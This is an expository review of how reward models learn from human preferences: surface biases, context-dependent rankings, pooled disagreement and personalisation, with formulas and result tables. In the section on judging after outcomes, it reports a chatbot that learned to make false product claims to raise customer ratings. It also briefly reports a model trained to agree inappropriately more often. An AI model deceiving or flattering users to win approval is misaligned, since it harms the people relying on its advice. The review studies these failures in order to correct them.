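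Training can correct for a judge who follows the surface if it takes into account what the judge could see and believed. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck, according to the researchers. But in those cases the program was given the judge's exact beliefs, and the developers of a real dataset would have to guess them.

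### What better judging achieves

Adding judges of the same kind can make a shared bias worse. If five judges each independently have a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer in a conflict pair, the majority chooses it 68% of the time.

More expert judges find more errors. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers themselves found factual errors in almost five times as many ordinary answers as the crowd workers did, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of expertise from those of time and motivation. The workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, at a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few people can check two answers for seven kinds of error that quickly.

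Giving judges more time is also expensive, and the programming judgements already cost up to $9 each. The stories in the question task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, five times the limit that Wen and colleagues set. The answer key came from three to five people per question with no time limit. The researchers did not try other limits, so the experiment doesn't show how much each extra minute would improve accuracy.

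The clearest measured gain from sources and AI assistance comes from the Skywork project, where human checking raised benchmark scores about eight times as much when the judges had search engines and the other aids. The scores don't directly show how many more errors the judges caught.

Hosking and colleagues spent twice as much per pair on separate error checks as on overall scores. When workers marked errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those marks more closely than other workers' scores did, partly just because the same person gave both. A separate check makes factual errors count for more in the final choice, but it can't account for errors the checker missed, and these workers missed most of them.

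AI critiques and debates between models could help people find such errors, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies had tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors. AI help can also introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge whose scoring guide emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with guides that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted the result in both directions.

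Judging an answer after its consequences are known avoids some of these problems. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advised customers on purchases. Only the chatbot could see every product's features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,200 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $900 scored 0.75.

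When customers rated the chatbot's advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction while their true score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. When customers rated the advice after learning how the purchase turned out, both satisfaction and the true score rose. A language model played the customers who supplied the training data and also simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues report that a study with real people also found better purchases and higher satisfaction. Collecting ratings after a simulated outcome requires a simulator that doesn't take the chatbot's claims as fact. It also requires a task with a clear outcome, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and writing a poem has none.

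Even a perfect expert would have to check many pairs to repair an existing dataset. In the worked example with 1,000 pairs, the judges got 60 conflict pairs wrong, and finding them all means checking the 870 pairs in which the longer answer won. The corrected labels also have to replace the old ones. If a builder adds expert labels for all 100 conflict pairs but keeps the originals, and the experts pick the better answer 90% of the time, the better answer wins 65% of the combined comparisons of those pairs and length still gets a weight of 0.79.

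### When a preference for style is legitimate

Giving weight to an answer's length or structure is sometimes justified. Lambert objects to the old complaint that training on preferences changes "just style", because the way an answer presents information affects how useful it is. In his comparison of answers from the same models before and after this training, the later answers keep the facts but put the definition first and add headings and numbered lists, which makes them easier to use. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people's preference for lists was about as strong as the reward models', so a developer who removed all preference for lists would be overruling those people.

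Style can also win votes without making answers more helpful. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model in Arena that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and it reached second place. Lambert reports that the version Meta released ranked far lower. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but he also observes that Arena's users tend to see longer answers as more thorough and trustworthy.

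One way to tell whether judges are using a surface feature to guess accuracy or prefer it for another reason is to give them the facts they lacked and ask them to choose again. If they stop preferring an assertive answer once they learn it is wrong, they were using its tone to guess its accuracy. If they still prefer an answer with headings when they know both answers are correct, they want the headings for some other reason.

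Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf but not someone who wants the capital of France, so a legitimate preference for them should be strong for some requests and absent for others. Hosking and colleagues found some of this sensitivity in preferences for length, since people preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem. Researchers can also measure usefulness without asking for preferences, by giving two groups the same facts in different formats and testing which group finds and understands them better.

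## Rankings that reverse when the context changes

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic if it is meant to hold whatever the circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. "Paris" is a better answer than "Lyon" to a question about the capital of France in almost any circumstances, but a preference for numbered steps is non-basic because they suit only some requests. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that annotators must make non-basic judgements in many comparisons, perhaps most. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the reader lives.

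One example is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Of two answers, the first covers vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s, and the second covers demand, sales and supply chains. A student writing for a nutrition class needs the first answer, while a student preparing for a business competition needs the second. The request mentions neither purpose, so an annotator who sees only the request and the answers has to guess. If most annotators guess that the essay is for a nutrition class, the reward model learns to favour nutritional facts and will rank the answers wrongly for the business student.

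### Errors in judging and errors in inferring the context

Pitis and colleagues separate two ways in which a model can get such a comparison wrong. Suppose a request could come from several contexts, and p(z) is the probability of context z given the request. They take the value of an answer to be its average value over those contexts. The true gap in value between two answers is then

Δ = Σ p(z)·Δ(z),

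where Δ(z) is the gap in context z and the sum runs over all the contexts. A model's estimate has the same form but uses its own probabilities, p̂(z), and its own gaps, Δ̂(z). Subtracting the estimate from the true gap, then adding and subtracting Σ p(z)·Δ̂(z), gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)·[Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)] + Σ Δ̂(z)·[p(z) − p̂(z)].

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

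|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)·|Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)|·|p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The total error is at most the error in judging the answers given the context plus the error in inferring the context. A wrong guess about the context causes more error when the model's ranking depends heavily on the context.

Suppose that 70% of the people who send the pizza request are in a nutrition class and 30% are in a business competition. The nutrition essay is better by 2 points for the class and worse by 2 points for the competition, so the true average gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. A model that considers the two contexts equally likely, and estimates the gaps as 1.5 and −1.5, predicts an average gap of zero, which is an error of 0.8. The bound on the error is 1.1, of which 0.5 comes from errors in judging and 0.6 from errors in inferring the context.

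For one student in the nutrition class, the true gap is 2. If the model wrongly assumes the context is the business competition, it predicts −1.5 and is off by 3.5 points. If the student names the class and the model uses that information, the error falls to 0.5.

A more detailed context makes judging easier but makes the context harder to infer. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context could even name the winning answer, which would make judging trivial but inferring the context as hard as writing the answer. They suspect that useful contexts lie in between, because one statement about a user's purpose can settle many comparisons. The bound does not show which of the two errors is larger in practice. Its target is also the average over contexts, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training generally does not recover when the choices come from several unrecorded contexts.

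### Building pairs that reverse

To test how well models judge once they have the context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset that gives each pair of answers two contexts, one favoring each answer. They took about 42,000 requests from UltraFeedback that had no single correct answer. For each request, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two answers, with each answer better on a different criterion. The instructions ruled out directly opposed criteria, such as conciseness and detail, and required both answers to be high quality.

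GPT-4 Turbo then checked its own work and rejected cases that did not meet the requirements, leaving about 32,000. It also wrote a scenario that implies each criterion. After a further check, 10,167 paired samples remained for training and 1,000 for testing. No request appears in both sets.

A reward model that ignores the context gives a pair of answers the same score gap, g, in both contexts. Its average loss over the two records is

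½ [ −log σ(g) − log σ(−g) ],

which is lowest at g = 0, where it equals 0.69, the loss from guessing. Conflict pairs balance one surface feature against value. Reversed pairs balance every property of the answers at once, including length, headings and overall quality, so the model can only improve on guessing by using the context. In training, Pitis and colleagues drew one of the two records at random from each pair, which preserves this balance on average.

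The table shows the share of comparisons in which each model picked the right answer. The last column covers Multifaceted Bench, another team's dataset. Its contexts are system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation.

| Model | No context | Stated criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
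| The same model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without context, every model scored close to 50%, as the design requires. Before the extra training, the models used stated criteria fairly well but did worse when they had to infer the criteria from a scenario. Training on reversals almost closed that gap. The 10.8-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence of a general skill than the 98.5% result, because the test pairs for the latter came from the same process as the training data.

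Pitis and colleagues also trained the Mistral model on 40,000 comparisons from an earlier dataset that records a criterion with each pair. Those criteria seldom change the winner. On the matching test set, the Mistral model's accuracy was 89.4% without the criterion and 91.5% with it. Training on this data reduced accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%. The two training sets differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a model learns little from recorded context if the same answer would have won anyway.

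### From synthetic contexts to human votes

GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the dataset's criteria, scenarios and answers and decided which cases to keep. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that selecting clear cases made the comparisons rather easy once the context is known. They checked 100 comparisons of each kind and agreed with the labels on 97% of those with criteria and 95% of those with scenarios, but the sample was small and no outside judges took part. The data is mostly in English and contains only single requests rather than longer conversations, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

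Some of the pairs may also be solvable by matching words. In the pizza example, the scenario and the criterion for the first answer both mention nutritional and historical information, and the answer contains the words "nutritional" and "historically". A model that rewards this overlap would do well on the pair without learning to judge what the student needs. The dataset also offers little help with length, because the instructions discouraged criteria about the level of detail. It probably contains few cases in which one reader needs a long answer and another needs a short one.

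Results were less encouraging on human votes from Chatbot Arena, which come without a stated context. GPT-4 Turbo inferred one from the request and the two answers, but this raised accuracy only from 77.6% to 79.3% for the original Mistral model and from 77.2% to 78.1% for the one trained on reversals. When GPT-4 Turbo was also told which answer had won, accuracy reached 85.9% and 90.9%, respectively. These higher figures are not a fair test of prediction, because the context can reveal the winner. But they suggest that the trained model could follow a suitable context, and that the main difficulty was inferring one.

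Several choices by the same person can help a model predict that person's other choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the test set as five imaginary users would, each with a written profile. The trained model matched these labels 52.8% of the time with no profile and 80.3% with the true one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's choices, the model matched 76.2% of the time with 32 choices and 63.7% with two. Real users may be less consistent than these imaginary ones, whose choices all came from the same language model.

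*RMGAP* (2026), a newer test, suggests that current reward models still have trouble with reversals. Researchers produced four answers in different styles and had a language model write a separate request to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants legal precision, while a longer, more casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series averaged 70.0 and 68.0 out of 100, only slightly better than an older Skywork model's 64.7.

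### An instruction to prefer bad answers

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether an explicit instruction could reverse a model's usual ranking. They told the models that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would disagree with the recorded choices as often as it normally agrees with them. The table gives the results on the Arena votes.

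| Model | Usual agreement with the votes | Agreement when told to prefer bad answers | Agreement if it fully reversed its ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1% | 71.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 77.6% | 64.8% | 22.4% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 77.2% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 35.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 28.0% |

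UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on UltraFeedback, barely changed its choices. The two large general-purpose models reversed many but not all of theirs. Training on reversals helped the Mistral model, but it still agreed with about half the votes, when it should have disagreed with most of them. Few people want bad answers, so this failure may do little harm in itself. But a teacher might well ask for a weak essay to mark in class, and a reward model that always favours the strong essay would train a language model to ignore that request.

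### How much reward models use the request

If a reward model can miss such a direct instruction, it may also give little weight to the original request. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems. The reward models had learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, not from comparisons. Each model scored several solutions to a problem and picked the best one, first with the original question and then with the question removed or replaced by a different one. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over four test sets.

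| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Original question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 solutions | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B, 16 solutions | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B trained on whole solutions, 8 solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B trained on single steps, 8 solutions | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

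Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is consistent and make little use of the question. Without the question, the smaller Skywork model lost only 0.4 points, but that was about a fifth of the 2.1 points it had gained from selection. The Llama model trained on whole solutions lost 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain.

A worked solution also tends to repeat the numbers in the question, so removing the question may remove little information. In all four cases, substituting the wrong question reduced the benefit of selection more than removing the question did, and both Llama models then did slightly worse than with no selection. In a separate test of the smaller Skywork model, changing the numbers in the question disturbed its scores more than removing the question did. The models must therefore be comparing the solution with the question when they have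 one. The evidence supports the first part of the conclusion, that the models look for consistency, better than the second.

Current reward models can usually tell whether an answer belongs to a request. *Poolwise* (2026) paired answers with their original requests and with substitutes, and the original pairing scored higher 94% to 97% of the time. When a fixed reply replaced the answer, the original request did no better than chance against randomly chosen ones, so its advantage came from the match between request and answer. However, recognising an answer to the wrong question is easier than noticing that one of two relevant answers strays from the question.

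In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models score answers that drift from the user's question. They rewrote each winning answer into two longer versions, one that stayed on topic and one that strayed slightly. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time.

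Their method tries to separate the part of an answer that reflects the request from the part that would look the same for any request. They collected 20,000 requests with four answers each, most of them from different language models, and trained a small network, the decoder, to reconstruct a numerical representation of the request from each answer. Answers to the same request share its subject and purpose but differ in wordiness and flattery, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they share. The squared reconstruction error, s, is low when the answer reflects the request well.

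They add this error to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k·(s⁺ − s⁻) ),

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the errors for the winner and the loser and k sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the reward gap is 1. Normally the loss would be 0.31. If the winner reflects the request better and the adjustment is −1, the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. If the winner reflects the request less well and the adjustment is +1, the loss is only 0.13 and the pair has little further effect.

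With this adjustment, the 9-billion-parameter model preferred the version that stayed on topic 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. But RRM, which adds new comparisons to the training data, reached 85.9%. With a smaller model, RRM scored 75.5% overall and the adjustment scored 74.5%. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement, or more, without the decoder.

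A false answer can reflect the request as well as a true one, and when the decoder was used to predict which of two answers people had chosen, it was right 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. A refusal to help with a harmful request may also look off topic to the decoder. Lu and colleagues switch off the adjustment when the preferred answer reflects the request much less well than the rejected one, but accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. Their method makes the reward model more sensitive to the request's subject, but human choices are still needed to show which relevant answer is better.

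### When the context is the user

Chatbots can now use memories, which are facts about the user kept from earlier conversations. A judge that sees these memories has much more context than the request alone provides, but it must still decide when that context matters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. For each request, the same language model wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories and one without any. A language model had selected requests for which the memories made a large difference, so the results do not describe all requests.

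The users did not generally prefer personalised answers. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, users preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and judged the rest about the same. When the model was encouraged to use memories wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memories in 34.6% of comparisons and the one without in 49.3%. Someone who once asked for explanations suited to their profession may now want a general overview, and an answer that applies the old preference would then be too narrow.

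Automatic judges favoured the memory answers far more often than users did. In the 291 comparisons where users had a clear preference, they chose the memory answer 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model that received the memories chose it 81.1% of the time. The Skywork model agreed with users in 52.9% of comparisons when it received the memories and 58.8% when it did not. With only 291 comparisons, the drop could be partly chance, but the memories did not improve agreement. They seem to have led the model to reward any mention of the user's life.

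The researchers then trained a logistic regression model on the users' choices, using features that a language model had proposed to explain them, such as whether the memories were relevant to the request. The regression model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of users it had not learned from. Without the memory features, it predicted 67.0%. Ten of the users repeated some judgements three days later, and where they had originally had a clear preference, they chose the same side 73.9% of the time.

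Surface features had the largest weights in the model. A one-standard-deviation increase in the memory answer's headings relative to the plain answer's multiplied its odds of winning by 1.9, and length had almost as much effect. The same increase in the relevance of the memories multiplied the odds by about 1.5. Users may have wanted the headings, or the better answers may have had more of them.

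The model that wrote the answers mattered too. The published accuracies imply that a rule that always chose the memory answer for GPT-5.2 and Claude-Opus-5, and the plain one for Gemini-3.1-Pro, would have been right about 64% of the time. Writing that rule requires knowing the results, but it shows how much of the 72.8% could come from recognising which model wrote the answers. Separating good use of memory from one model's style would require more comparisons in which the same model uses the same memories well in one answer and badly in another.

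A reward model told whose preferences to follow may still not follow them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) prompted reward models to reflect the opinions of particular demographic groups and found that this was not enough to correct the models' poor match with some groups.

### Avoiding stereotypes and losing the context

A preference that is usually desirable can make a reward model less sensitive to context. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests this with StereoSet, a collection of short passages, each with three possible next sentences. Two follow from the passage, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it, and the third is irrelevant. A model that avoids stereotypes should favour the sentence that contradicts the stereotype over the one that expresses it. If it also favours the irrelevant sentence over the stereotyped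 one, it may be ignoring the passage to avoid the stereotype.

Four of the five reward models studied closely preferred the stereotypical sentence to the irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. That figure rose to about 64% for race and 68% for religion, where the model avoided stereotypes most strongly. Across 16 reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more strongly tended to have a weaker preference for the sentence that fitted the passage (a rank correlation of 0.63).

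The training data may have taught these models to penalise stereotypes without teaching them that a reply also has to fit the passage. However, InternLM2-7B also slightly preferred irrelevant sentences to ones that contradicted the stereotype, so avoiding stereotypes cannot be the whole reason. The models in the correlation also differ in many other ways. Among the highly ranked models, the three that avoided stereotypes most were the only ones that did not prefer the fitting sentence, and two of those three came from the same family.

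The wording of the task had an even larger effect. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly told InternLM2-7B to continue the passage, the share of pairs in which it preferred the irrelevant sentence fell from 56% to about 13%. The share in which it preferred the sentence that contradicted the stereotype also fell, from about 59% to 45%. The instruction made the model more sensitive to the passage, but the model no longer avoided stereotypes overall.

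## Unrecorded context and disagreement between judges

A choice can depend on facts that nobody records, such as the judge's income or the instructions they received. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model. When a builder pools many people's choices without recording who made each one, the judge's identity is hidden context. So is the criterion in Anthropic's HH dataset, where people labelled some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model still has to give each answer one score, so it combines these different judgments into a single ranking.

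### How pooled choices become one ranking

Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The judges compare all the pairs and make no mistakes. The table gives the share of judges who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column. It also gives the scores from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices, with A's score set to zero.

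| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although most judges prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, but B wins only 40% of them.

The scores follow the average win rates, which rank items in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens under four conditions: the data is unlimited, every pair is equally likely to come up, the model can give any item any score, and training includes a penalty on large scores so that a best fit exists. Leaving aside the penalty, the best fit makes each item's predicted wins match its actual wins. An item with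 score s has predicted wins of

Σ σ(s − rⱼ),

where the sum runs over the scores rⱼ of all the items. This sum rises with s and is the same function for every item, so the item with more wins must have the higher score.

If the builder removes C, A beats B in 60% of the remaining comparisons and scores 0.41 higher, though no judge has changed their mind. B had come first only because it always beat C, so the choice of items to compare affects how the model ranks the others. The mix of pairs also matters, as in the earlier analysis of comparison frequency. If A against B made up 80% of the comparisons and each other pair 10%, A would come first even with C in the data.

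Ranking B first is defensible, since no judge puts B last and 40% put A last. But the builder may not know that training ranks by average win rate. This rule also gives judges a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A falsely ranked C above B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would come first.

### Strong preferences and weak ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of the students have low incomes and the information is worth 10 points to them, while the others find it a nuisance and value it at −1. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to prefer answers without it.

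If the information were worth only 2 points to the students who need it, the average value would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking does match the average values when the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution for every item. Random slips by judges may come close to meeting this condition, but income does not, because it affects the value of grant information far more than that of most other advice.

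### The other item in the pair

The second item in a pair can also change how a judge sees the first. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, Bower and Balzano (2020) suppose that people compare two items on the features that stand out in that pair and ignore the rest. Their model is

P(i beats j) = σ( Σ wₖ (uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ) ),

where uᵢₖ is the value of feature k for item i, wₖ is its weight, and the sum includes only the features that stand out. In one version, these are the features on which the two items differ most. The true ranking uses all the features.

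This can produce a cycle even if all the judges share one true ranking. Take three answers with these marks, where every feature has equal weight:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose judges compare two answers only on the feature where the answers differ most. A and B differ most in accuracy, so A usually wins. B and C differ most in clarity, so B usually wins. A and C differ most in detail, so C usually wins, although it has the lowest total. With a weight of 0.3 per mark, A beats B 86% of the time, B beats C 86% of the time and C beats A 82% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these choices rank the answers in the right order, but the scores are nearly equal and predict that A beats B only 51% of the time.

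Bower and Balzano cite an experiment in which people compared the compactness of legislative districts. District A beat B in 100% of comparisons and B beat C in 67%, but A beat C in only 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. Bower and Balzano's model can fit such choices and recover the true weights, but it assumes that the features that stand out in each pair are known. A builder who guesses these features incorrectly may get the wrong weights.

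People's choice between two options can also depend on which other options are available, as Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson's *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) describes. For example, an option can become more popular when adding a more extreme one makes it the compromise. In *Pacos*, Li and Zhao (2023) asked 647 people to choose a seller of bathroom scales from two sets that shared two sellers but had different competitors. In the first set, 45% chose one of the shared sellers and 40% chose the other. In the second set, those figures were 25% and 53%. A model with one fixed score per seller can't fit both results, because it keeps the ratio between two sellers' shares the same regardless of which other sellers are in the set.

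When researchers split a choice among four answers into pairs, as with Community Alignment, each pair leaves out the other two answers the person saw, and these may have affected the choice.

In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee found another reversal, in which people's preferences depended on whether they judged items together or separately. One music dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one, those shown the new-looking one would pay more. Without a comparison, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Annotators usually see two answers side by side, but a chatbot's user often reads just one, so a reward model may give weight to differences that the user wouldn't notice. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the larger dictionary is probably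 more useful despite its cover.

### How often judges disagree, and about what

Builders often treat disagreement as error and keep only the majority's choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four judges each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five. Judges preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between judges, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far lower than in the filtered HelpSteer3 data.

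The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned each pair one or more causes of disagreement. The table lists the main causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

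People therefore differ in their preferences about length, and reward models also overvalue it. A single weight for length would suit some judges and not others, even if it matched the average exactly. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not mistakes. That is plausible, but they had to infer the causes, and they agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs (a kappa of about 0.6). They may also have underestimated how much disagreement comes from mistakes, since the crowd workers studied by Hosking and colleagues missed most factual errors.

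### Keeping the labels and predicting a spread

A builder who keeps every judge's label can at least see which pairs judges disagree on. A Bradley–Terry model can't make full use of this, because an even split gives both items equal scores whether the judges are indifferent or have strong opposing preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

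P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of judges prefer A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. An answer with a wide spread sometimes beats much better answers and loses to much worse ones, which is how ordinary comparisons can reveal the spread.

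They tested this on HH without telling the model which criterion the judges had used. The method detected that something was missing from the record, since the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

The spread can also be used to give each answer a cautious score, such as the lowest 1% of its distribution. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A second version of their method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, did so for 32.1% with the average score and 13.4% with the cautious score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. But the cautious score penalises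 any answer that people disagree about, so it would also lower the score of the Pell Grant information.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this method in *Diverging Preferences* by also training on ties and on the strength of each preference. Suppose the difference between two answers' scores varies across judges with an average of zero, and a judge calls a tie when the difference is smaller than 0.5. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, about 90% of judgements are ties. If it is 2, about 20% are ties and 45% are strong preferences for one answer or the other. A record of winners alone would show an even split in both cases.

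The table compares the methods on two tasks. Accuracy is agreement with all the individual labels. Detection is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a pair on which judges agreed, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
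| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of five grades | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Keeping all the labels did not help the Bradley–Terry model detect disputes. Predicting a mean and a spread improved detection without reducing accuracy, but detection is still far from reliable.

Chatbots that act as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, one picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). A developer could use a model's predicted spread of scores to find disputed pairs and remove them from a test, but the spread doesn't show which answer a particular user needs. Pitis and colleagues make this objection to score distributions and prefer to state or infer the context.

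### Judges for individual users

If the record includes who made each choice, a builder can train a judge for each person or group. In the example with three answers, this would recover both rankings exactly. But real people each supply few comparisons, and their recorded traits may explain little about their choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 131 Arena users, with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 PRISM participants, with a median of 22. It uses pairs on which AI judges disagreed, so the test is harder than usual.

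A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no information about the user correctly predicted 56.7% of the Arena choices and 54.4% of the PRISM choices. With demographic details added, it predicted 53.9% of the PRISM choices. A method that writes a description of the user from past choices and selects some of those choices as examples raised accuracy to 62.0% on Arena and 57.0% on PRISM. The examples seem to account for most of this model's improvement, since they achieved 62.0% and 57.8% without the description, while the description alone gave 53.7% and 53.8%. The margin of error on Arena is about 4 points either way.

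*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of data by also using the preferences of similar users. Its judge writes a description of the user and a set of weighted criteria for each request, scores the answers several times, and averages those scores with others based on similar users' preferences. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods, and about 3% more from repeating the scoring and including similar users.

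*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs in which one answer meets a user's particular needs and the other avoids them. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 72.4% to 75.9% in three subject areas without seeing anything about the user. Adding the user's past questions generally lowered reward models' accuracy, but converting those questions into explicit criteria first recovered the loss and sometimes improved on the original accuracy. People rated the rejected answers lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 against 4.9 to 5.0, although Ma and colleagues say that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user. Some of the models' success may come from the difference in helpfulness.

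The best evidence on whether people notice the benefit is in *PRISM-X* (2026). Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later. Each participant compared four language models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often participants liked each model's first answer best. With four models, chance is 25%.

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM choices, with a learned profile for each user | 31.8% |
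| Trained on everyone's pooled PRISM choices | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
| No extra training, but with a written user profile | 17.7% |

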